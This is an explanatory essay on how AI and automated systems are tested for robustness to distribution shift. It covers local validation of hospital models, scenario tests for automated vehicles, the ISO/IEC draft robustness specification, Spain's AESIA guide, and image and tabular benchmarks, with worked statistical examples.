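*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) responds to failures like those of the sepsis model. It argues that good performance at one outside hospital is weak evidence of good performance at the next, since patients, equipment and clinical practice differ. It recommends that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use.

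A hospital would first run the model on recent patients without acting on its output. Staff would compare the predictions with what happened to the patients, including in the groups that matter locally, and then decide whether to use the model, adjust its alert threshold, retrain it or reject it. They would repeat the comparison at fixed intervals and after events such as buying a new scanner. The hospital doesn't have to predict which shift will occur, because its own data already contain it. Epic moved in this direction in 2022, when it revised its sepsis model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

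The proposal works least well at small hospitals. Suppose a large hospital has 5,000 admissions in the test period, a small one has 500, and 7% of admissions at both involve sepsis. The large hospital has 350 cases from which to estimate the share the model catches. If the true share is a third, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. The small hospital has 35 cases and a margin of about 16 points, so it could easily mistake a poor model for a passable one. It can wait for more cases, but the longer it waits, the more likely it is that conditions have changed again.

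Hospitals are also short of staff and money. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that, of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more resources were more likely to run these checks. A rule that relied on local validation alone would therefore protect patients least in hospitals that can't afford it.

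Local validation is better as an addition to testing before sale than as a replacement for it. If the manufacturer doesn't test at several sites, each hospital has to discover the same defect separately, and a model that fails everywhere will still reach the market. The FDA acknowledges that testing before sale may not fully control the risks, and it recommends a plan for monitoring devices afterwards. But it generally doesn't require such a plan for devices it clears as substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

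### From a declared domain to a list of scenarios

Regulators ask for tests of automated vehicles in particular situations because fatal crashes are too rare for a manufacturer to collect a representative sample of driving and count the deaths. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles, gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to drive that many hours, and a substantial software update during that time would raise doubts about whether the earlier hours still counted as evidence.

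The process begins with the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. It restricts them to roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Within those limits the manufacturer declares its own conditions, for example German motorways, speeds up to 110 km/h, day or night, and rain but not snow. The system has to recognise when it is about to leave this domain and ask the driver to take over. (A manufacturer can make the tests easier by declaring a narrow domain, though it then has a less useful product to sell.)

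Engineers next divide the domain into attributes. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing such domains, groups them into the road and its surroundings, environmental conditions, and moving elements such as other traffic. Each attribute needs a range, such as how sharp the bends can be, how heavy the rain can get, or how fast other cars can travel.

Engineers use the attributes to derive the events that the system may have to handle. ISO 34502, a standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, covers three sources of problems: the system may fail to perceive something, other traffic may disturb it, or the vehicle may not respond to its commands as expected. For motorway traffic, engineers can build a grid of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 types of scenario by combining three road layouts (main carriageway, entry and exit), two actions by the automated car (keeping its lane or changing it) and four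 actions by another vehicle (cutting in, moving out, accelerating or braking). Some will be harmless, but the grid makes it hard to overlook a combination.

At this stage a scenario is only a description, such as "another car cuts in on the main carriageway". To test it, engineers name its parameters, give each a range, and pick values from that range. With five parameters and ten values for each, one type of scenario yields 100,000 combinations. Engineers run most of these in simulation, repeat a selection on a test track, and drive on public roads to check that the simulation is realistic.

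The EU regulation also derives scenarios from the operating domain, in broadly the same way. For example, a shuttle that never leaves a 30 km/h zone needs a test in which children step out between parked cars, but not one in which it merges onto a motorway. The regulation separates nominal scenarios, which the vehicle can expect in ordinary operation; critical scenarios, which include rare events and require an emergency response; and failures of the system itself.

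### Which collisions must the system avoid?

No vehicle can avoid every collision, so Regulation No. 157 requires only that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The word "foreseeable" limits the parameter ranges to be tested, and under ISO 34502 engineers can set these ranges from recorded traffic. For example, if 99.9% of recorded cut-ins had a sideways speed below some value, they might test only up to that value, although where to put the cut-off is disputed.

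Among the remaining combinations, a crash is "preventable" if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. The guidance in Regulation No. 157 uses a simple model of this driver. The modelled driver notices a cut-in when the other car has moved 0.375 metres from its usual path, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

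Imagine that an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h in the left lane when a car in the right lane, doing 54 km/h, moves over in front of it. The closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the other car is 1.9 metres wide, and it moves sideways at 1 metre per second. The remaining parameter is the gap between the two cars at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The regulation uses this moment for a separate, binding rule on cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision then exceeds

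v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it has matched the other car's speed. Here it gives 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which at this closing speed is a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In this example it was visible for 1.1 seconds.

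The model driver notices the movement 0.725 seconds before the tyre reaches that point, and so begins to brake 0.425 seconds after the tyre reaches it. In those 0.425 seconds the gap shrinks by 4.25 metres. It shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and by 3.9 metres under full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of 13.7 metres.

| Gap at the moment of intrusion | Time to collision | Must the system avoid a crash under the formula? | What happens to the model driver |
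|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.0 s | No | Hits the other car at a closing speed of about 27 km/h |
| 13 m | 1.3 s | Yes | Hits it at about 12 km/h |
| 20 m | 2.0 s | Yes | Avoids it |

In the 13-metre case, the crash is unavoidable according to the driver model, but the formula still requires the system to avoid it, so whether a crash counts as preventable depends on which of the two is used. In the 10-metre case, the system does not have to avoid the crash, but it must not switch itself off or abandon its strategy. If the other car had moved sideways at 1.8 metres per second, it would have been visible for only 0.61 seconds, and the rule would not have applied at any gap.

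A cut-in test of this kind can also miss the shifts that matter most to a machine-learning model. If the simulation gives the system the exact position of the other car, it tests whether the system decides to brake but not whether it detects the car. A detector trained mostly on ordinary cars in daylight might recognise a trailer at dusk half a second late. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 5 metres during that delay. This is why ISO 34502 treats perception separately, and why a thorough tester would repeat the cut-in with low sun, spray, a dirty sensor and unusual vehicles.

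The newest rules prescribe less and require a broader argument from the manufacturer. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and run a company-wide safety management system.

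This suits a system that drives in cities as well as on motorways, where a single formula for cut-ins would cover little of the danger. It also lets the manufacturer choose more of the conditions again, and makes the result depend on how well the authorities can challenge the argument. The FIA, a worldwide federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the adoption, but its advocacy director, quoted in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

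### Samples or scenarios?

The FDA's representative samples and the vehicle regulators' scenario tests measure different things. Let q_d be the share of use under condition d, and r_d the system's failure rate under that condition. A representative sample estimates the overall failure rate, which is the sum of q_d r_d over all conditions. Scenario tests examine r_d for each listed condition, however rare.

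Suppose a device always fails under a condition that affects one patient in 10,000. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and a representative sample of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of including no one with the condition. A scenario test would reveal the failure at once if the condition were on its list. But passing every scenario on the list gives no estimate of how often the system will fail in use, unless the testers also know how common each scenario is.

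The main objection to representative samples is that a few sites can't represent thousands. If a device fails at one hospital in five, a test at three randomly chosen hospitals has a 51% chance (0.8³) of missing the problem. With ten hospitals, the chance is still 11%. The FDA would presumably answer that manufacturers shouldn't choose at random. If the failures occur mainly in community hospitals with older scanners, a company that deliberately includes such a hospital will probably find them, as long as it also looks at results separately by site and equipment so that the failures aren't lost in the average. Deliberate selection works for differences that people already know about, but local validation and monitoring are a better defence against unknown ones.

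Critics of scenario testing point out that no list of scenarios is complete. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024), the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Each element was foreseeable, but few engineers would have thought to list the whole sequence. The accident shows how hard it is to write such lists, but it is not evidence that the UN rules failed, because the car was not subject to them.

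Defenders of the list reply that nobody proposes to rely on it alone. The UN's general method for assessing automated driving combines scenario tests with audits of the manufacturer, driving on real roads and reporting after sale, so an accident in one city can become a test scenario for every later vehicle. This helps prevent repeat accidents, but preventing the first accident of a given kind depends on whether the system responds sensibly to a situation its developers did not anticipate. Real-road driving before approval is too brief to show much about that.

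Medical regulators may soon need lists as well. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices accept open-ended inputs, such as a patient's typed questions, and the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is exploring a two-stage evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify. The first stage, similar to a scenario catalogue, would benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and ability to generalise. The second would confirm its performance under real or clinically representative conditions, much as a representative sample does. The FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open which cases the benchmarks should contain.

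## How is a shift test written so that a system can pass or fail it?

A company that decides to test its software on Austrian speakers still has to specify which speakers to use and what counts as an error before the software can pass or fail. Otherwise, two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same product. The most detailed guidance on writing such a test is the planned third part of the international series on neural network robustness. A joint committee of two international standards bodies issued it as a draft, DIS 24029-3, in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

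The text may still change. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, the project entry from the Serbian standards body (ISS), lists 28 April 2026 as the closing date for the enquiry on the draft. Even the final version would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless it also became a harmonised standard.

### The parts of a specification

The draft's requirements, spread over several clauses, amount to seven things that a provider has to write down. In the table, the interview software uses a model to decide whether a spoken answer mentions a required qualification, such as a driving licence.

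| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Domain of use | Job candidates in Germany, speaking Standard German on a video call |
| Shift and its severity | Candidates from Austria, with slight, moderate or strong regional accents |
| Expected behaviour | The model still decides correctly whether the answer mentions the qualification |
| Data | 2,000 answers from German interviews and 500 from Austrian ones, to the same questions |
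| Metric | Share of answers that the model classifies correctly |
| Pass mark | A performance drop of less than 6 percentage points |
| Repetition | Every six months, and after any retraining |

Anyone who claims to follow the draft must document the domain, justify the choice of data and set a threshold for passing. The draft only recommends describing the type, variability and intensity of the shifts. This is a weakness because a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the shift is. For example, a drop of 6 points may be excellent when the test uses strong accents but poor when the accents are slight.

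A test needs a separate entry for expected behaviour because a correct system should sometimes change its output. The draft distinguishes stability, where the output must stay the same, from sensitivity, where it may change within a limit. For example, if a tester adds a friendly sentence to the end of a product review, a system that rates the writer's mood should become more confident that the mood is positive, or at least not much less confident. For an AI agent that acts in several steps, the tester can check whether it ever reaches a forbidden state, although the draft warns that a sample of sequences can miss some that lead to one. If a provider relies on the system to recognise unusual inputs and pass them to a person, the test should measure how reliably the system recognises them.

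After release, the provider must regularly collect new data that represent actual use and test the system on them against the same thresholds as before. The draft leaves the interval to the provider's risk assessment. It also recommends a new test when the provider moves the model to different hardware, since a model that calculates with fewer decimal places may behave differently. If the system keeps learning, the provider must test each update on the old and new data, which would reveal whether a recogniser had become worse at Standard German while learning Austrian German.

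### Two routes to a list of shifts

The draft describes a top-down and a bottom-up method for finding the shifts to test. In the top-down method, the provider divides the domain into conditions, then divides those further. For an automated car, environmental conditions divide into weather, lighting and road conditions, much as in the vehicle standards, and each of these can be divided again. For the interview software, sound quality might divide into microphone, room and connection, and room into echo and background speech. The draft recommends the top-down method at the start of a project, when there is no record of failures to learn from.

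Working bottom-up, the provider collects failures from the field and looks for kinds of disturbance that nobody had listed. Recruiters might report garbled transcripts, and an engineer might find that most come from headsets with a certain noise filter. The provider then has to gather new recordings from such headsets, including recordings the system handles well. On a test set made only of the reported failures, the system would score close to zero by construction, and the score would not show how often these headsets cause trouble.

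A top-down list is limited to what its writers thought of. Bottom-up lists miss failures that nobody noticed. For example, a recruiter will notice a transcript full of nonsense but might miss one that turns "I have no licence" into "I have a licence". According to the draft, both routes have merits and drawbacks, and providers are expected to use them at different stages.

### Inside or outside the domain?

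The draft requires the provider to state whether a test concerns in-domain or out-of-domain robustness. In-domain robustness is how well the system handles special conditions within its intended domain. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, the draft's examples include distant speech in the background, a poor microphone and words borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness is how well the system handles inputs that typically occur outside that domain, such as Austrian German.

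The division between in-domain and out-of-domain robustness is less clear for distribution shift. The draft describes "distribution-shift robustness" in its clause on in-domain assessment, but its definition of out-of-domain robustness also covers familiar data that are "distributed differently". Its example is a recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used on a population that is 80% men. The men all belong to the intended domain. Elsewhere the draft defines a domain as a region among all possible inputs. A region doesn't specify how often each input occurs, so a change in proportions can't take a system outside it. The example fits only if the provider has made the proportions part of the domain.

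The provider's duties depend on this classification. Within the domain, testing must cover as much as possible, and each part must meet its own threshold. If a provider treats Austria as a separate part, this would stop it from hiding 100 Austrian interviews in an average with 900 German ones. Outside the domain, the provider chooses which alternatives to examine, and the draft presents the results mainly as useful information for users. So a bad result on Austrian German means the product fails at its stated purpose if the company put Austrian German inside the domain, but may lead only to a warning in the instructions if the company put it outside.

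The draft's scoring rule subtracts out-of-domain performance from in-domain performance. Taken literally, it can't score a test with background noise, because the draft lists background noise as an in-domain condition. The sensible reading is to subtract performance under the shift from performance under ordinary conditions, whether the shift is labelled in-domain or out-of-domain. A provider can avoid the problem by naming the two data sets in the specification and stating the consequence of failing each test.

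### Data and scoring

The draft describes three kinds of data set. A common data set is a single collection that resembles the data expected in use, and the tester usually alters it automatically as part of the test. Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as the same answer with and without traffic noise. Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, such as German and Austrian interviews, which may differ in size and source.

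Pairs make it easier to find the cause of a difference, but they are often impossible to get. One person can't give the same spontaneous answer both as a native of Berlin and as a native of Graz. When a test uses two separate collections instead, the draft requires the condition under test to be the main difference between them. The chest X-rays from Shenzhen and the United States would not meet this requirement, because their labels also differed. The draft also recommends keeping test data independent in meaning from the training data, so that a system can't score well just because its training data contained the same sentences.

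Two of the draft's scoring methods are most relevant to shift tests. One measures the drop in performance, and the draft describes it as especially useful for out-of-domain tests. The other sets a requirement for each test case, such as "the verdict must not change", and measures the share of cases that fail. If the requirement concerns only whether the output changes, the tester doesn't need to know the right answers, which can save a lot of work.

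The same results can pass under one of these methods and fail under another. Suppose the company plays 500 recorded answers to its model, first clean and then with traffic noise. The model gets 460 right (92%) on the clean recordings and 435 right (87%) on the noisy ones, so the performance drop is 5 points. The noise turned 35 right outputs wrong and 10 wrong outputs right, so the model's output changed in 45 of 500 cases, a failure rate of 9%. With a limit of 6 on either measure, the model passes on the drop and fails on the failure rate. A useless model that always answers "no licence" would have a failure rate of zero, because its output never changes.

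A limit on the drop in performance also favours systems that start out poor. If one system falls from 92% to 85% and another from 80% to 76%, a 6-point limit rejects the first and accepts the second, although the first is better under both conditions. A specification can prevent this by also setting a minimum performance under the shift.

The draft also covers methods that estimate how far an input must change before the model's decision does, or how sharply the model's outputs curve. It recommends these methods for comparing models, not for assessing them in absolute terms, so they can't provide a pass mark.

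### Is a measured drop of 5 points a pass?

Under the draft, the provider must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it based on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. A provider that sets no threshold at the start of the project must set one during development, based on the system's baseline performance. Like the AI Act's similar rule, this doesn't ensure that thresholds are strict, since a provider could set a limit of 30 points beforehand and justify it plausibly. The draft gives no figures, and who should supply them is disputed.

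The draft counts a system as robust if the "measured performance drop" is lower than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 6 points, and a model gets 92% of 2,000 ordinary answers right and 87% of 500 answers from Austria. The measured drop is 5 points, so the model passes.

But these are samples, and other samples would have given somewhat different figures. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases, the standard error of the drop is

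√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) = √( 0.92 × 0.08/2,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/500 ) = 0.0162,

or 1.62 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.8 to 8.2 points. The data are compatible with a drop well within the limit and with one well above it.

A rule therefore has to state whether the estimate itself must be below 6 points or the upper end of the interval. The draft's wording points to the estimate, and its pass rules don't mention sampling error. The choice makes a large difference with these sample sizes:

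| True drop | Chance of passing if the estimate counts | Chance of passing if the upper end counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 98% | about 50% |
| 5 points | 73% | 11% |
| 8 points | 13% | less than 1% |

If passing depends on the estimated drop, about one in eight systems with a true drop of 8 points passes, and a provider has little reason to collect more data once it has a favourable result. If passing depends on the upper end of the uncertainty range, the measured drop has to be about 3 points or less, so many adequate systems fail, but a provider can improve its chances by testing more cases. That is a good incentive where cases are plentiful, but it could be a heavy burden for a rare dialect or disease. The upper end seems the better choice where a failure could hurt someone, and it fits the AI Act's phrase "probabilistic thresholds" better.

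For the upper end of the interval to fall below 6 points when the measured drop is 5, the margin of error must be less than 1 point. Adding only Austrian answers can't achieve this, because the 2,000 ordinary answers alone contribute a margin of 1.2 points. About 7,200 answers in each set would be enough, giving an interval from 4.0 to just under 6.0. If ordinary answers are easier to collect, 20,000 of them and 5,100 Austrian ones would work equally well.

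Even then, a provider can't count on passing. If the true drop is exactly 5 points, the system will fail about half the time because the measured drop will be above 5. For an 80% chance of passing, the provider needs about 14,700 answers in each set. Pairs need fewer answers for the same precision. In the test with traffic noise, 500 answers played twice give a margin of 2.6 points, whereas two separate sets of 500 would give 3.8.

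All this assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the 500 Austrian answers come from only 20 candidates, 25 from each. If the model struggles with one candidate's accent, it will tend to get several of that person's answers wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With a correlation of 0.1, the 500 answers carry as much information as 147 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3.2 to 5.6 points. So a specification should give the number of speakers, patients or sites as well as the number of cases.

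### The Spanish test for false police reports

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a test procedure in its non-binding guide to the AI Act's robustness requirements. The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the coming European standard for robustness, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg list from July, lists that part as "Transparency". This suggests that DIN's entry for Part 2 has a current abstract, on transparency, but an outdated title. It also suggests that robustness now belongs to Part 5.

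The guide's example is a system that helps the police detect false crime reports. The worry is that a few keywords could decide the verdict. The most serious error is to label a genuine report false, because the police may then not handle it properly. The provider takes equal numbers of genuine and false reports from its verification data and makes altered copies of each, changing 5% of the words at random using a broad general list of Spanish words. It then examines how the system responds to the copies and the originals.

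This is a synthetic shift with paired data, and it tests whether small random changes in wording alter the output. AESIA calls this local robustness, meaning robustness near the tested examples, and acknowledges that the result doesn't extend to other examples. It recommends making the local tests as extensive as possible and also verifying global robustness, which is a guarantee over all valid inputs. A global guarantee is hardly attainable for free text, because nobody can state the valid range of a police report as they can for a temperature or a dose.

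Randomly changing 5% of the words in a report is a bad way to find out whether a detector relies too heavily on single words, which is the problem that motivates the test. For example, a detector might label a report false whenever it contains the word "hooded". If the word occurs once, the test replaces it in only about 5% of the altered copies. The verdict stays the same in the other 95%, so the detector looks stable even though a single word decides the outcome. The provider would find the fault more reliably by replacing each word in turn, or by swapping words that it suspects of having too much influence.

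Some changes of verdict, however, would be correct. Random replacement can remove a "not" or turn a stolen car into a stolen umbrella, and a report that no longer makes sense may need a different verdict. The guide doesn't specify how to treat these cases. The provider could have people check a sample of the copies, or use only replacements that preserve the meaning.

The test also can't show whether the verdicts are right, since a detector that is consistently wrong would pass. It omits most of the ways reports change in practice, such as a new kind of online fraud, a new police form, or victims from a region that the training data barely cover. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether a system's response to altered words predicts its response to these natural shifts.

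The equal split between genuine and false reports helps measure both kinds of error, but it distorts the overall figure. If the verdict changes for 2% of genuine reports and 10% of false ones, the average is 6% in the test but only 2.4% in use, where 5% of reports are false. Reporting the two rates separately would be better, especially because relabelling a genuine report as false is the error that matters most.

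The guide's example has no pass mark. A provider could add one, such as requiring with 95% confidence that the verdict changes from genuine to false in fewer than 1% of genuine reports. The provider would need about 300 different genuine reports to show this, even if no verdict changed. A thousand altered copies of ten reports would not be enough, because copies of the same report tend to give similar results.

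AESIA's guide sets out a general six-step procedure: set objectives and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide. If robustness is insufficient, the provider changes the system, the data or the experiments and repeats the process until it reaches its goal. The guide also notes that a threshold is not always specified in advance and that a provider may choose one during development. This is compatible with the ISO/IEC draft only if the provider fixes the value before the final assessment.

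Repeating a test until the system passes can let through a system that should fail, even with a fixed threshold. The system with a true drop of 8 points has a 13% chance of passing a single test judged by the estimated drop. If the provider makes five changes that have no real effect and tests each version on fresh data, the chance that at least one version passes is about 50%. If the provider reuses the same data instead, it gradually fits the system to that test. A specification can guard against both problems by reserving a final data set for one use and requiring the provider to report every earlier attempt.

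Another example in the guide does cover natural change. It assumes that the content of police reports will change over time, and lets officers enter the true outcome when the system has made an error. These corrections give the provider new failures to learn from, as in the bottom-up route, but not a failure rate, because nobody checks the reports on which officers accepted the system's verdict. To estimate that rate, the police would also have to investigate a random sample of those reports.

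### Combinations of shifts

In use, a candidate may have a strong accent, a cheap microphone and a bad connection at once. Their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Noise alone might cut the score by 3 points and an accent by 4, but together they could cut it by 15, because a listener who can't recognise a word from its sound relies on the words around it, and the noise has obscured those too. The draft therefore requires tests of "meaningful combinations" in addition to testing each disturbance separately where possible, but it doesn't specify which combinations are meaningful.

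The number of combinations grows quickly as shifts are added. With five shifts (accent, microphone, background noise, speed of speech and connection) at three severities each, there are 15 tests of a single shift. There are 90 tests of two shifts together, because there are ten pairs of shifts and each pair has 3 × 3 combinations of severity. Counting every combination of one to five shifts gives 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 tests. In general, k shifts at s severities give (s + 1)ᵏ − 1 combinations, so a sixth shift would raise the total to 4,095.

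Testing synthetic shifts mainly takes computing time, since the tester can add noise to the same recordings repeatedly. Natural shifts require new data for each combination. At 500 answers each, the 90 pairs would require 45,000 answers, and some pairs might be too rare to provide 500.

More tests also mean more wrong verdicts. Suppose a system is good enough in all 90 pairs, and each test has a 99% chance of correctly passing it. If the results are independent, the system has only about a 40% chance of passing all 90 tests. A rule that requires a pass on every combination needs larger samples or a correction for the number of tests, and must specify which.

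Engineers can reduce the work by testing several combinations at once. For five shifts that are each either absent or at one of three severities, 16 well-chosen conditions cover every pairing of settings for any two shifts. But most of these conditions contain several shifts, so a poor result in one doesn't show which pair caused it, and the tester has to separate the shifts to find out.

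## Do benchmark shifts resemble the shifts that systems meet in use?

A provider that needs shifts to test can start with public benchmarks, ready-made test sets that researchers use to compare models. They cost little to run, and anyone can repeat the result. But a benchmark contains only the shifts its makers could produce or collect, which may differ from those a product will encounter in use. For image classifiers, robustness to artificially damaged pictures has been a poor predictor of robustness to newly collected ones. With tabular data, such as census or credit records, much of the harm to performance comes from changes in the correct answer for the same inputs, and some benchmarks can't contain such changes.

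### How benchmarks produce their shifts

The best-known synthetic benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet test photographs. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, group the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Pixelation, which affected fifty seemingly identical classifiers so unevenly, is one of the fifteen. The method costs little because the original labels can be reused, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after artificial fog is added.

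ImageNetV2's makers repeated the original collection process as closely as they could to gather new photographs, but small differences in the process still lowered the models' accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that people do about equally well on the old and new pictures, so harder images alone don't explain the drop. The shift is natural but accidental, and it doesn't correspond to any change that a particular user would expect.

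To build WILDS, Koh and colleagues started from applications and chose the shifts with specialists in each field. One dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and models have to recognise animals at cameras that supplied no training images. Another has tissue samples from five hospitals and reserves one hospital for the test. In the satellite dataset, the training images end in 2013 and the test images come from 2016 to 2018. A model's score on that dataset is its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

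These shifts are much closer to what a provider would meet, but WILDS can't show how often such shifts lower performance, because it leaves out the ones that don't. The drops in all ten of its datasets therefore don't show that a new camera or region usually causes a drop.

Researchers long neglected tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, education and health care, each with its own shift. In one, a model predicts whether people with low incomes have public health insurance, and the shift is in disability status. This shift is realistic because people with disabilities may be less likely to answer the surveys that supply the training data. *TabFSBench* (2025) covers shifts in which the columns themselves change, as when a bank stops recording its customers' occupations.

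Many researchers still make their own shifts from ordinary datasets. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) split each of 16 public datasets 80/20 along every feature in turn, and kept it if a statistical test detected a shift. For example, a model might be trained on the youngest 80% of people and tested on the oldest 20%. The test confirms that the two parts differ, but that is no reason to think anyone will use the model this way.

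### Do damaged pictures predict results on new ones?

Taori and colleagues made the largest early comparison, testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general quality. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points, while the first has lost only 5.

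Their solution is to compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They fit a curve β to the standard models, which had no special training for robustness, so that β(x) is the usual accuracy after the shift for a model with ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy before the shift and acc₂ its accuracy after it. Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 66% after the shift, and those with 90% get 78%. The first model in the example has an effective robustness of +9 points and the second −2.

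The measure does not reward a model merely for being good in general, but a provider can calculate it only with results from many comparable models. Researchers had published hundreds for ImageNet, whereas a company with one speech recogniser for job interviews would struggle to get enough.

Taori and colleagues then checked whether models with high effective robustness on corrupted images also had it on ImageNetV2. Among the models with special training or extra data, the correlation was only 0.24, so effective robustness on corrupted images explained about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. No synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to all the natural shifts, although some, such as changes in brightness, did better than others. The training methods that protected models against corruptions mostly gave little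 or no protection on new photographs.

Training on far more data helped somewhat. In the best case, the performance of a model trained on 300 million additional images dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, instead of the usual 8.6. Another model trained on the same images showed no benefit.

A model can also have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. In a test that scored models on their worst result among neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two video collections. But after the shift they scored on average 8.5 points lower than the same kind of model without that training, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy. A regulator who set a pass mark for effective robustness alone might approve the less accurate model.

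Another of their results is relevant to the bottom-up method of listing shifts, in which a provider collects failures from the field. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one standard network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored close to chance on it, but for stronger models each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The stronger models improved much more slowly on test sets that weren't built around one model's mistakes. A provider that tests each new version only on its predecessor's failures may likewise see a rapid improvement that users won't notice.

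Laugros and colleagues are more optimistic about corruptions, provided that the tester chooses them well. They examined whether training a model on one of 40 candidate corruptions made it more robust to another, and used the results to sort the corruptions into six categories. These are roughly blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions, fine-grained noise, spatial changes such as rotation, and a mixed remainder. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they were from the same category and 0.10 if they were from different ones.

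They then assembled thousands of random selections of corruptions and compared each with five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2 and a collection of artistic renderings. Selections of six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural sets, compared with 0.72 for one corruption from each of the six categories and 0.75 for three from each. ImageNet-C and a related benchmark each averaged about 0.70 or less. So a benchmark that combines noise, blur, rotation and colour changes is a better test than one that contains only several kinds of noise.

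For ImageNetV2, however, the two existing benchmarks did better than the new selections, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. These are surprisingly high, since Taori and colleagues found only 0.24 for the same natural shift. The main reason is probably that Laugros and colleagues measured the plain performance drop, and more accurate models tend to lose less on both corrupted and new pictures. The two drops can therefore be strongly correlated even if the corruptions reveal nothing beyond the ordinary test. Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that comparing drops requires models with similar accuracy on the ordinary test, and they report that theirs meet this condition. But their models range from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on a great deal of extra data, so the accuracies probably differ considerably.

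A provider can still use the advice on variety, since a balanced set of corruptions takes no more work than an unbalanced one. But the evidence doesn't support using corruptions in place of natural shifts. Something similar may be true of text, including the Spanish procedure of replacing random words in police reports. Taori and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' robustness to synthetic one-word substitutions carried over only to a limited extent to natural ones.

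### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

A separate shift test would be largely unnecessary if accuracy before a shift reliably predicted accuracy after it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it does for many image datasets. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

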